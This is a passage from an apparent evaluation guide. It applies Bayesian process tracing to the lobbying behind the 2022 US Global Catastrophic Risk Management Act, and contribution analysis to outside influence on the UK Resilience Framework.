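| 20 September | Cornyn and Padilla introduce a new version of their bill |
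| 11 October | Peters and Portman file the Act as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill |
| 13 December | The Senate committee publishes its written report on S.4488 |
| 23 December | The Act becomes law as part of the annual defence authorisation act |

The separate bill never became law, and LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists it as having died in the Senate. The committee's report is therefore an awkward guide to what happened. It came out ten days before the Act became law and describes a version that Peters and Portman had already replaced in October.

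At the August meeting, according to the committee's report, Portman and Padilla offered a substitute text that included technical drafting help from government agencies, clarified definitions, and changed the requirements for reports and exercises. The committee approved it by voice vote. Three days later, Cornyn and Senator Maggie Hassan joined as cosponsors. So within six weeks the bill had incorporated comments from the executive branch and gained the support of both senators behind the related bill.

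In October the Act became part of a large amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), with fifteen subtitles of committee business. The Act was the first subtitle, and others dealt with satellite cybersecurity, the safety of places of worship and the government's electric vehicles. The Senate did not vote on the amendment when it was filed, but the final defence law included a revised form of the Act.

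### How the text changed

The bill as introduced required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. With the committee's support, he was to assess the risks for Congress, report on whether the government's continuity plans could cope with them, and write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a disaster. The enacted version, reproduced in the U.S. Code, drops the continuity report and gives the other duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security, in coordination with the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

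Because three full versions have dates, an evaluator can narrow down when each change happened:

| Provision | Introduced, 23 June | Amendment, 11 October | Enacted, 23 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary, with the head of FEMA |
| Report on continuity of government | Yes | No | No |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
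| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Experts to consult | Experts on global catastrophic and existential risks, including from outside government | The same | Experts on a list of hazards, from pandemics to emerging technologies |
| Who leads the national exercise | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security | The head of FEMA |

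The version that the committee approved in August still had the President's interagency committee and the continuity report, so both disappeared between August and October. The changes to the forecast and the experts came during the last ten weeks. In the same period, the bill gained a rule that the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The definition of global catastrophic risk also became milder. The June bill covered events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation, while the enacted definition that Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks* omits "destroy".

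Most of these changes narrowed the Act or made it more acceptable to agencies. They look like the work of officials and congressional negotiators protecting their own responsibilities, although the texts do not show who asked for them.

The strategy for civilians has a more complicated origin. Cornyn and Padilla's *Keeping Everyone Safe and Securing Lives by Emergency Readiness Act* (2022), or KESSLER Act, matches the corresponding parts of S.4488 almost word for word. Both bills call for "non-reliance on government relief during periods of heightened tension" and direct planners to assume that the armed forces are too busy with a conflict to help. The parts on an implementation plan, a national exercise, recommendations and a final report also match closely.

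Portman and Peters introduced their bill three weeks earlier, but this does not show who wrote the shared passages. Cornyn's office may have had a draft for months, Portman's office may have written the passages, or both offices may have received them from somebody else. Cornyn and Padilla also gave a different reason for wanting the strategy. Their findings concerned adversaries attacking connected infrastructure, and their bill never mentions global catastrophic or existential risk. The revised KESSLER Act of September would have had the President supplement existing disaster response plans, much as the amended S.4488 already did.

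### The explanations to compare

The claim to test is that the Act would not have been included in the defence law of December 2022 without organised lobbying. It has four main parts or rival explanations.

If lobbying was responsible for the Act, outside groups should have contacted the sponsors' offices before June, or rescued the Act later, when it was about to be dropped. Their ideas should appear in the text, and the parts they cared about most should have had some protection.

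If the sponsors acted out of their own interest in the subject, their staff should have been working on it before any lobbyist contacted them. Portman was leaving the Senate at the end of the term, as one participant pointed out in *Two US Senators have introduced a bipartisan bill*, an online discussion among people concerned about existential risk. A retiring senator has one last chance to pass his bills, which could explain Portman's urgency but not why he chose this subject.

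Members of Congress could have decided to plan for disasters because of Covid-19, without anyone lobbying them. If so, the sponsors would probably have mentioned the pandemic often, and perhaps written a bill mainly about disease.

The defence bill could explain why the Act passed, but not why it was written. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for six decades, and members attach measures to it that would never get their own vote. If that mostly explains the Act's passage, the Act should have been added to the bill alongside other committee business and met little resistance.

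These explanations can easily all be true. Lobbyists might have brought the idea to a senator who was receptive because of the pandemic, and the senator might then have put it into the defence bill. To test whether lobbying was necessary, an evaluator has to compare that account with one in which the sponsors, the pandemic and the defence bill were enough without lobbying.

### The lobbying record

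The most direct evidence of a campaign is ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk*, which summarises the fund's disclosures. The disclosures list four lobbyists and both versions of the bill, S.4488 and H.R.8574. The summary does not include payments, filing dates or the names of the fund's donors.

The bill numbers help date the lobbying. H.R.8574 did not exist before 28 July 2022, and both bills expired when that Congress ended in early January. At least some of the lobbying therefore almost certainly took place in the second half of 2022, before the Act became law. The claim that lobbying helped the Act to pass survives this hoop test. The timing does not support the claim that lobbying produced the bill, because the disclosures do not show that anyone from the fund spoke to Portman or Peters before they introduced it.

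Passing this test should not raise the probability very far. The starting range, a few per cent to a little under one half, comes from general studies of lobbying and already covers only measures that had a campaign behind them and passed. Counting the existence of lobbyists as new evidence would therefore use the same fact twice.

The lobbyists' former jobs are new information. Natalie Enclade had directed FEMA's work on individual and community preparedness and been on loan to the Senate committee that handled the bill. Ryan Berger had been deputy chief of staff and legislative director to Senator Joni Ernst. Andy Keiser had been chief of staff to Representative Mike Rogers of Michigan. People with these careers know whom to contact, and Enclade knew both the committee and the agency that would have to do much of the work the bill required. But this is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because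 almost any well-funded campaign in Washington hires former staff, including campaigns that change nothing.

The Act's fate was finally decided in the defence bill, but ProPublica does not list that bill among the measures mentioned in the fund's filings. This counts slightly against the claim, because one would expect the bill to appear if the lobbyists had concentrated on getting the Act into the defence law. However, the lobbyists may have mentioned the defence bill without its number, or described the work by the name of the original bill. The KESSLER Act is missing from the list too, which suggests that the fund cared more about assessing global risks than about the civilian strategy.

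Some of the people involved may have kept working on the subject after 2022. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements* shows that the firm Navigators Global later lobbied on catastrophic risk for Global Shield. A filing in the U.S. Senate's lobbying database lists Philmore B. Anderson as the firm's contact, and one of the Action Fund's four lobbyists was a Phil Anderson. If they are the same man, he would be a good witness to both campaigns. The shared name does not show that Global Shield helped pass the Act, and Founders Pledge's account of the organisation is about implementing it.

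### Public support from outside Congress

In August 2022, just after the House companion bill came out, two former members of Congress called for Congress to pass the Act that year. Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former chair of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in the military news site Breaking Defense (2022) that few items on the agenda deserved higher priority.

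Andy Keiser, by then one of the Action Fund's lobbyists, had been Rogers's chief of staff in Congress. This makes it more likely that the article and the lobbying belonged to one campaign, though the two men may simply have agreed. It also gives an evaluator a reason not to count the article and the lobbying as independent. If Keiser asked Rogers to write the article, it was part of the lobbying, and an evaluator who finds it learns little beyond the fact that lobbying took place.

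The article came too late to explain why the senators introduced the bill. It might have helped afterwards, but nothing connects it to a decision by any senator. It is more informative about the content. Carson and Rogers described two "critical steps", the risk assessment and the review of continuity plans. The second of these was gone by October. The supporters of the Act could not protect a provision that two of their most senior voices had singled out, or they gave it up to save the rest. Either way, this is evidence against a claim that lobbying made the Act stronger than it would otherwise have been. (Global Shield's later claim about a review of continuity plans concerns this same subject.)

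The Federation of American Scientists published its support on 3 August, the day of the Senate committee's vote. Its article called the bill the Global Catastrophic Risk Preparedness Act, instead of the Management Act, and said it would set up a task force, although the bill called for a committee. These mistakes are only weak evidence that the federation was commenting from outside. People who had helped to write the bill would probably have got these details right, but the Senate committee's own press releases also got the name wrong, calling it the Global Catastrophic Risk *Mitigation* Act.

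The online discussion of existential risk offers a similar clue, because its participants worked out from press releases which senators had sponsored the bill. If a large part of that community had organised the bill, somebody in the discussion might already have known who the sponsors were. But three or four people could have worked on it quietly, with no reason to say so on a public forum.

### What the sponsors said

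After the committee approved the bill, Portman gave his reasons in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*. He said the pandemic had shown there were "deadly risks over the horizon", and also mentioned runaway uses of artificial intelligence. In an earlier release, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Peters emphasised that the country must be able to function during a catastrophe. It also mentioned another recent bill of his, on detecting threats from weapons, so he already had an interest in disasters of this kind.

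These statements fit the view that the sponsors had their own motives, but fit the lobbying account almost as well. Senators do not usually thank lobbyists in press releases. A senator persuaded by an advocate would give the same public reasons as one who had thought of the bill alone, and might sincerely believe them.

The pandemic explains why the senators were willing to act better than it explains what they proposed. They introduced the bill more than two years after Covid-19 reached the United States. It covered asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, and it called for expert estimates of the chance of human extinction over 30 years. The idea for such a broad bill must have come from something besides Covid-19, perhaps an advocate, a staff member who had read the literature, or a government document.

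### Where the language came from

"Global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" were established terms among researchers and advocates long before 2022. Their presence in the bill makes it very likely that its writers had encountered ideas from this field. It is much weaker evidence that a lobbyist introduced the terms, because they had also reached the government by other routes.

One of these routes is visible in the committee's report, which cites *Global Trends 2040*. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the US intelligence community, published that document in March 2021. Carson and Rogers also quote from it, including its warning that advances in technology may increase the number of existential threats. The council's analysts listed runaway AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A Senate staff member could have taken the vocabulary and much of the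 argument for the bill from this one official source. Advocates might have pointed it out to the committee or influenced the analysts who wrote it, but each claim would need its own evidence.

In its footnotes, the committee's report also cites *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, by the non-profit Global Challenges Foundation, for its list of dangers. The citation shows that someone on the staff used the foundation's work, or at least wanted to cite it. But the report came out in December, six months after the bill, and staff often look for references after the text is written. To show that the foundation supplied ideas for the bill, an evaluator would need a staff memo from before June that cited its work, or distinctive wording in the bill that had appeared first in a foundation document.

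### How much the defence bill explains

The October amendment is the best public evidence that the Act did not need its own campaign to pass. Peters and Portman led the committee, and they put their Act at the front of a package of committee business. A bill sponsored by a committee's leaders has a good chance of being included in such a package whether or not lobbyists ask for it. The bill was also cheap, in that the Congressional Budget Office told the committee it would not affect direct spending, although the office did not estimate what agencies would spend to carry it out. The committee had approved the bill without a recorded vote.

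Lobbyists would answer that being in the package did not guarantee that the Act would become law. Negotiators on a defence bill receive far more proposals than they accept, and an unfamiliar measure about human extinction could have been easy to cut. An evaluator could test this by checking which of the other fourteen subtitles reached the final law and which of them had paid lobbyists. If nearly all survived, the Act probably needed no special help. If most failed and the survivors had organised support, lobbying would look more important. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and groups may choose to lobby for measures that are already doing well, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a press release.

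### What the public record supports

The public record indicates that the Action Fund paid experienced lobbyists to work on both bills, and that respected outsiders publicly backed the Act. It also suggests that ideas from research on catastrophic risk probably contributed to the text. It does not show whether the lobbying contributed, and it gives no good reason to believe that the Act would have failed without that work. The evidence that lobbying mattered is weakest for the civilian strategy, because two other senators were promoting nearly the same text for their own reasons.

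The evidence that could settle more of this is mostly in private files:

| Missing evidence | A finding that would favour the lobbying claim | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate calendars and emails from before 23 June 2022 | Advocates proposed the bill before the staff had begun work on it | The staff were drafting it before any advocate contacted them |
| The earliest drafts, with the names of the people who sent them | The sections on risk assessment arrived from outside | Committee staff or agency lawyers wrote them |
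| Notes from the negotiations on the defence bill | Negotiators cut the Act and restored it after lobbyists stepped in | Nobody ever tried to remove it |
| The Action Fund's full filings and grant records | Paid work began in the spring and covered the defence bill | Work began only after the committee had approved the bill |

A draft from outside government would be smoking-gun evidence that advocates supplied wording, but it would not show that they were a but-for cause. The negotiators' notes would be more useful for that, since they could show the Act being removed from the defence bill and then restored. The staff would also be better witnesses than the senators. The committee's report credits Portman with offering the substitute text in August but does not list him among the ten senators present at the meeting.

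### Objections to the method

A common objection to Bayesian process tracing is that the analyst makes up the numbers. No data from past cases show how likely a retired congressman would be to write an article if lobbying were decisive, or if it were not. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who developed a detailed version of the method, concede in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017) that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously. They argue that writing them down is still useful because it shows exactly where people disagree. For example, two evaluators of the Act might agree that the article is weak evidence and disagree only about the October package. They would then know to study what happened to the other fourteen subtitles.

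Evaluators can also try several numbers and see whether the conclusion changes. In the next table, the starting probabilities cover the range from the general studies. The ratios are illustrative judgements about all the public evidence on the Act. Someone impressed by the sponsors' control of the package might choose one half, and someone impressed by the lobbyists' connections might choose two. The last column assumes strong new evidence that lobbying made a difference.

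| Starting probability | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 93% |
| 45% | 29% | 45% | 62% | 98% |

On the current public evidence, the answer depends mostly on the evaluator's initial estimate, so a single figure for the Act would be misleadingly precise. A ratio of 50 would lead even a sceptic to think that lobbying probably mattered. In this case, writing the numbers down shows that more argument over the public evidence is unlikely to produce agreement, though it does not make any of the numbers right.

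Another objection is that Bayes' rule compares mutually exclusive explanations, while real causes usually work together. If Covid-19 and lobbying were both necessary for the Act, it makes no sense to ask which one caused it. Fairfield and Charman propose writing out the combinations as separate explanations. "The pandemic and the sponsors' interest were enough" and "the pandemic and the sponsors' interest were enough only with lobbying" cannot both be true, though both include the pandemic. However, the list of combinations grows quickly, and an evaluator can easily leave out the correct one.

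Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce proposed a simpler approach for evaluators, called contribution tracing, which tests one claim about a contribution against the possibility that the claim is false. The claim is only that a programme played a specified part, so it can be true even if other causes contributed too. But it could be false in many different ways. The Carson and Rogers article would be quite likely if lobbyists had run a vigorous campaign that made no difference, and much less likely if there had been no campaign. The evaluator therefore still has to judge how plausible each rival explanation is before estimating how probable the article would be if the claim were false.

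Contribution tracing also encourages evaluators to estimate how informative a piece of evidence could be before they collect it. This saves work and makes it harder to decide afterwards that the claim predicted whatever turned up. For the Act, an evaluator who did this would spend little time on further public statements, since advocates and senators would have made them whether or not the advocates had influenced the Act. The evaluator would start by asking the committee's former staff what they were drafting in the spring of 2022 and who had been in touch with them.

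## Contribution analysis, applied to the UK Resilience Framework

Process tracing works best on a claim about a single decision, such as whether a clause would have been included in a law without the advocates. British policy on national emergencies changed more gradually, through two years of reviews, consultations and committee reports in which many bodies asked for similar things. Evaluators often use contribution analysis in cases like this, a stepwise method for checking each link between an organisation's work and a result, and for weighing other influences on it.

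John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, introduced contribution analysis in 1999. According to Nielsen and Lemire's *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (2026), he first wanted to help managers make more use of the data they already collected about government programmes. From about 2008 he presented the method as a way to judge cause and effect where experiments weren't possible.

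### Mayne's six steps

Mayne set out the steps in a four-page brief of 2008, ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, which he wrote for an initiative on learning in agricultural research:

1. State the causal question. The evaluator decides which result to explain and how certain the answer needs to be, and considers whether an organisation of that size could plausibly have made an important contribution.
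2. Write the theory of change, which is the chain of steps from the organisation's activities to the result. Each link needs its assumptions, the risks to them, and the outside influences that might explain the result instead.
3. Gather the existing evidence on whether the expected steps happened, whether the assumptions held, and how strong the other influences were.
4. Assemble the contribution story, and identify its weak links.
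5. Look for new evidence where the story is weak, for example through interviews or surveys.
6. Revise the story, and go back to the fourth step if it is still not credible.

An evaluator can then claim a contribution if four conditions hold. First, the theory of change was plausible, and at least some of the main participants agreed with it. Second, the organisation did the work. Third, the expected chain of results occurred. Fourth, the evaluator examined the other influences and either found that they had not contributed significantly or acknowledged their contribution.

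Mayne also distinguished three levels of rigour. At the minimal level, the evaluator shows only that the theory is sound and that the organisation delivered what it promised. This can be enough for a vaccination programme, because earlier research has established that the vaccine works. At the level of direct influence, the evaluator also shows that the organisation's work helped change the behaviour of the people it dealt with. At the level of indirect influence, the evaluator extends the evidence to the final results. The minimal level is of little use for evaluating advocacy, because no body of research shows that sending a paper to a ministry reliably changes policy.

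### A necessary part of a sufficient package

The 2008 brief left it unclear what "contributed" meant when a result had many causes. *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) defined the term using a causal package, a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. A contributor is a necessary part of such a package, even though it could not have produced the result alone and another package might also have produced it.

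The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose standard example was a house fire. A short circuit burns down a house only if something flammable is nearby and nothing puts the fire out. Together these conditions are sufficient for the fire, but without the short circuit the others would not be. The house could also have burned down for another reason, such as a dropped cigarette, but the short circuit was still a cause of this fire.

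Suppose an official will lengthen the horizon of a risk assessment if she has the time, her minister's permission and one credible outside recommendation. Together, these conditions are a sufficient package, and the recommendation is a necessary part of it. An organisation that only signs a letter of support afterwards is not part of the package, and neither is one whose paper she never reads. If two think tanks each send her a recommendation and she relies on both, there are two sufficient packages, each needing only one of the recommendations. Both think tanks therefore contributed, although neither was a but-for cause.

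By design, the method does not estimate the organisation's share of the credit or determine what would have happened without it. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, accepted that the method alone does not show how important each factor was, let alone the size of its effect, and doubted that questions of relative importance had quantitative answers. He had warned in 2008 that asking "to what extent" a programme caused an outcome may be meaningless when many other factors also affected it. He preferred to ask whether it was reasonable to conclude that the programme had made a difference.

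Even so, the evaluator has to judge something that did not happen, because calling the recommendation a necessary part of the package means claiming that time and permission would not have been enough without it. The but-for test differs in that the evaluator imagines only the first think tank absent, rather than both. Palenberg (2023), in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, describes how Mayne's views changed on whether the method could or should address counterfactual questions.

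### The British changes to explain

The internal National Security Risk Assessment has a public counterpart, the National Risk Register. Three changes to these documents are specific enough to test:

- Officials decided to assess some risks over five years instead of two.
- They published more of the internal assessment in the register.
- They began to treat chronic risks, such as climate change, separately from acute ones, such as floods and terrorist attacks.

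The causal question is whether outside advice contributed to each change. A small think tank could plausibly have influenced a paragraph about time horizons. It is much less plausible that the British government needed one to become interested in emergencies in 2021, during a pandemic.

In *2022 Statement on the Publication of Resilience Framework*, Dowden (2022) told the House of Commons that the Framework fulfilled the commitment in the Integrated Review of March 2021. In July 2021 the Cabinet Office consulted the public on its proposals for the strategy. That year it also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the risk assessment.

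A House of Lords committee began taking evidence on risk planning in November 2020. It heard 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions, and published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, on 3 December 2021. The government published the Framework on 19 December 2022 and the new register in August 2023.

For the second step, one theory of change will serve for all the outside bodies:

| Link | What has to be true | What else could account for it |
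|---|---|---|
| A body gives advice | Officials have not yet settled the point | Officials want support for a plan they have already made |
| Officials take it in | It reaches the people revising the assessment | They hear the same advice from others |
| It changes their minds, or gives them an argument to use inside government | They did not hold the view already | Covid-19 or their own experience had persuaded them |
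| They write the change into the assessment or the Framework | Ministers and other departments accept it | Ministers had asked for it |

The public record has plenty of evidence for the beginning and end of this chain, because the bodies published their advice and the government published its decisions. It has far less evidence for the two links in between.

### Who asked for what, and when

Several bodies left dated statements of what they wanted. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, answered the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on behalf of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their submission responds point by point to what officials had already proposed, so it also provides a record of those proposals. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* describes the Royal Academy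 of Engineering's part and names Joan Cordiner, a professor at the university, as the review's leader. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published its response two days after the Framework. Lord Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, gave his views at a hearing in March 2023, recorded in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023).

| Body and date | Longer horizon | More openness | Separate treatment of chronic risks |
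|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office's call for evidence, July 2021 | Set goals for 2030, and expected the work to continue far beyond then | Recognised the importance of transparency about risk | Gave catastrophic, complex and existential risks a category of their own |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 27 September 2021 | Asked for a clearer long-term orientation | Welcomed what officials had said on transparency | Asked for more work to identify and categorise catastrophic and existential risks |
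| House of Lords committee, 3 December 2021 | Criticised the neglect of long-term risks | Criticised secrecy, and wanted risk plans shared widely | Criticised the neglect of chronic risks |
| Royal Academy of Engineering, commissioned in 2021 | Worked with the government on the review that led to the change | Prompted it, according to the University of Sheffield | Recommended it, according to the University of Sheffield |
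| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 21 December 2022 | Wanted 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic risks | Not among its six requests | Suggested that such risks may need a separate register |
| National Preparedness Commission's chair, 27 March 2023 | Not among his opening points | Not among his opening points | Not among his opening points |

The December 2022 response and Lord Harris's evidence cannot have influenced the Framework, because both came after it was published. Both organisations may have given officials the same advice earlier, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in particular had been advising ministries for years. Any claim that they influenced the Framework must therefore rest on that earlier advice, and an evaluator would need dated copies of it.

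These bodies are also less separate than they appear in the table. Martin Rees, a member of the Lords committee, cofounded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jess Whittlestone helped write the Cambridge submission and also represented the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the response to the defence AI strategy. If an official heard similar advice from the committee and both centres, the advice may have come from a small group of people who read each other's work.

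### The longer horizon

In the Framework, the UK Government said it would "look to measure some risks over a five year period where appropriate". In the list of actions at the end, it added that officials had already updated the risk assessment in 2022 using the new method. They must therefore have settled much of the method before the Framework came out, but it is unclear from these passages whether they had applied the five-year horizon by then.

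The Royal Academy of Engineering had the clearest route to this decision. The government said it had carried out the recent review of the assessment "in conjunction with" the academy, and it listed the longer horizon among the resulting changes. But the University of Sheffield does not mention the horizon in its list of what the academy's review achieved. The idea could have come from the academy, from Cabinet Office staff, or from somebody who spoke to either.

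The Lords committee had a less visible route. Its members read the confidential version of the assessment and advised on possible amendments in two private conversations, one with Penny Mordaunt and one with Michael Ellis, who succeeded her as the responsible minister. Few advocates get such an opportunity. The committee did not publish its advice, so an outsider cannot tell whether the horizon came up.

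Members of the committee did not treat the five-year horizon as a victory. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a debate that January on the committee's report, in which Lord Clement-Jones, a committee member, complained that the government would not commit to looking beyond five years. The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that the main focus was the next five years and offered to discuss the point later. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had also called the new horizon insufficient.

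Their dissatisfaction is consistent with two explanations of the change. Officials may have meant to keep the two-year horizon, then extended it to five years as a partial concession to critics who wanted a much longer one. Or they may have chosen five years for technical reasons, since the Framework says they wanted to keep "a robust assessment of likelihood", which becomes harder further into the future. The critics contributed only if the first explanation is right. A Cabinet Office paper from early 2021 on the assessment's method could show which is correct.

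### More openness

The case for outside influence looks stronger on openness, at first. The Lords committee wrote in 2021 that the risk system had an "unacceptable and unnecessary level of secrecy" and that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily". A year later, the government said in the Framework that it would work towards sharing risk assessments with its partners as "our default position". It also promised to put more of the internal assessment into the register. On their own, these two documents might suggest that the committee had persuaded the government.

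The call for evidence weakens this conclusion. Officials had already proposed transparency in July 2021, five months before the committee reported, and Maas and colleagues welcomed the proposal in September. The committee's report cannot have introduced the idea. It might have encouraged officials to keep a promise they could otherwise have diluted, but that is a smaller contribution and harder to show.

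The committee could answer that its influence began before its report. It questioned the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit responsible for emergencies, near the start of its inquiry and again at the end, when it also questioned Mordaunt and the government's chief scientific adviser. This was all before July 2021, so officials knew the committee's concerns when they published their proposals. Covid-19 was also a reminder that councils, hospitals and companies need to know about a risk to prepare for it. Either the committee's questioning or the pandemic could explain the emphasis on transparency, and they probably reinforced each other.

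The University of Sheffield gives a simpler account, saying that the government declassified more information about risks than ever before "as a result of the review" by the Royal Academy of Engineering. This is a stronger claim than saying that the review contributed, because it names one cause and leaves out the others. Universities also have a reason to claim such effects, since the Research Excellence Framework rewards them with public money. The decision to publish more may well have come from elsewhere, with the review showing officials how to do it without endangering security.

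An evaluator cannot use contribution analysis here to separate one body's influence from that of the others. The committee, the academy and the Cabinet Office's own staff all favoured openness, at overlapping times and for similar reasons. Each of the 99 people and organisations that wrote to the committee could also claim to have influenced it, and through it the register. An evaluator can defend the claim that pressure for openness from outside the Cabinet Office was probably part of the package of causes, but the public evidence does not justify naming any one body as a necessary part of it.

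### Separate treatment of chronic risks

The academy has its best claim here. The University of Sheffield says that the register separates chronic risks "following a recommendation" in the academy's report, and that the Framework refers to 12 recommendations that the reviewers intended for immediate use. In the Framework, the government confirms that the academy took part in the review and lists the separation of acute and chronic risks among the resulting changes. There is some evidence for every link in the theory of change, since the Cabinet Office asked for the review, received a recommendation and followed it.

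The government might have moved chronic risks even without the academy. The Cabinet Office commissioned the review because it already wanted to examine its method, and it could have hired other engineers or a university department, who might have made the same recommendation. The Lords committee had also complained that the assessment failed to account for chronic risks. The academy still contributed, because officials used its report.

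The new register counts artificial intelligence among the chronic risks, but officials did not adopt the catastrophic-risk groups' view of the danger, so the groups' claim to influence is weaker than the listing might suggest. The Cambridge centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had both asked the government to pay more attention to AI, which they worried could cause sudden catastrophe or even human extinction. But the UK Government's *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022), a web page that officials later updated, defines chronic risks as challenges that "gradually erode" the economy, society, way of life or national security.

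### Requests that the government turned down

Several respected bodies shared other requests that did not succeed, which suggests that their advice alone was not enough to change policy. Many of these requests concerned who should oversee the government's work on risk. In March 2023, James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reminded the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that it had called for a government chief risk officer and that the Lords committee had called for an independent national resilience institute, neither of which existed. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, had made a similar proposal in a paper for the National Preparedness Commission, calling for a national resilience Act and a committee modelled on the Climate Change Committee, the statutory body that advises on emissions and reports on progress.

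Two parliamentary committees, a former minister and a think tank wanted stronger oversight from outside the responsible departments, but the government did not provide it. The three changes it did make were all to documents that the Cabinet Office controlled and had chosen to revise. This comparison suggests that officials' willingness was an essential part of the package and outside agreement could not substitute for it. It also fits the finding from American cities that governments more readily alter an existing message than introduce a new one.

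An advocate could count the new post of Head of Resilience as a partial success. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought the post could resemble a chief risk officer if the government gave it real powers, with one reporting line to the chair of a National Security Council sub-committee and another to the chair of an independent institute. Lord Harris later told the joint committee that, as he understood it, both of the resilience director's reporting lines ran to senior officials inside the government. He thought this weakened the post. An evaluator who searched the record for "dual reporting line" would find a match between the advice and the outcome, even though the government had not granted the independence the think tank wanted.

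### What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience claimed

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience claims less credit for the Framework in its public statements than a list of its successes might suggest. In the Centre's response, Ginns and his colleague Sophie Dannreuther called the document a "welcome first step" and praised the new resilience directorate, the annual statement to Parliament and the promise that every risk would have a clear owner. They did not say that the group had brought about any of these.

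In its response, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience then listed six areas that needed more work. Besides the horizon and the chief risk officer, it wanted an assessment of the country's vulnerabilities, with funding to address them, and an international forum on extreme global risks. It also asked the government to give extreme risks from AI, climate and biology more prominence, as the Cabinet Office had "originally called for". If, as this last request implies, officials were more ambitious about extreme risks in 2021 than in the final text, advocates are very unlikely to have been the main source of that ambition, and they could not stop it from fading.

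Ginns repeated the criticism in March 2023, saying that the Framework was a step in the right direction but not the "fundamental step change" Mordaunt had wanted, and that its arrangements for governing risk lacked ambition. Lord Harris thought a framework was less than a strategy, because a strategy implies results that people can measure a government against. The government had presented the same document as a "new strategy" in *Government to strengthen national resilience* (2022).

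The think tank sounded more confident in its later summary of the period. When it announced its *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience described 2023 as "a pivotal year for influencing the course of resilience to extreme risks". It pointed to Britain's leading role in AI safety and the new Biological Security Strategy, and did not mention the Framework. The Centre was claiming that the year and its own mission were important, but it did not say which decisions would have been different without its work, so an evaluator has no specific claim of influence to test.

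The two kinds of statement are compatible, because a group can lose most of an argument over one document and do better elsewhere. The group wrote the response to persuade officials to go further, which gave it a reason to stress what was missing. It used the annual report to thank funders and invite readers to support the work, so there it had a reason to stress achievement. The response is the better evidence because it is specific and appeared within two days of the decision. It is most reliable on what the group had wanted and failed to get, and much weaker on whether the group's earlier advice helped produce the parts it praised.

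### Does nearly everyone pass?

Critics object that contribution analysis makes it too easy to count as a contributor. Suppose that officials would publish more about risks once any two of six respected bodies had recommended it, and that all six did. Any two of the bodies, together with willing officials, make up a sufficient package. Each body belongs to five such pairs, so all six can say that they contributed, even though any four could have stayed silent without changing the result.

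Suppose instead that officials would have published more without any recommendation. Then their own willingness was sufficient, and none of the six contributed. The verdict changes from all six to none because of one fact about the officials, which outsiders seldom know. The British record on openness has this problem, since officials had proposed transparency before most of the advice arrived.

Evaluators have raised related doubts. Lemire (2010), in *Contribution Analysis*, argued that the method is good at identifying outside influences but does not adequately establish how strong they were. Nielsen and Lemire report that Vaessen and Raimondo, who applied the method to UNESCO's prizes in 2012, thought it was not yet a rigorous way to evaluate impact. Budhwani and McDavid (2017), in *Contribution Analysis*, also found methodological problems when evaluators used it, though they considered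 it useful and thought evaluators could make it more rigorous.

Mayne replied to his critics in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), arguing that a credible claim needs a causal narrative and that a robust theory of change protects against bias. He also said that the opinions of people involved are not central to the verdict. This answers one version of the objection, since a group cannot pass merely because its allies say it helped. But he also argued that outside causes play only a limited role in reaching a claim. That makes sense if the only question is whether the organisation was part of a package of causes, because finding another contributor does not disqualify the first. It does not help a donor who suspects that the other contributors would have been enough on their own.

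Evaluators of advocacy have tried to apply the method more strictly. Kane, Levine and colleagues adapted it for campaigns in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*. Their co-author Carlyn Orians works at ORS Impact, the consultancy that evaluated the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme. In slides for a later talk, Kane, Levine and colleagues (2018) recommended looking for alternative explanations to avoid confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports a favoured story. They also warned that the method takes time and requires access to policymakers. Access may not be enough, because some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders, as the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* points out.

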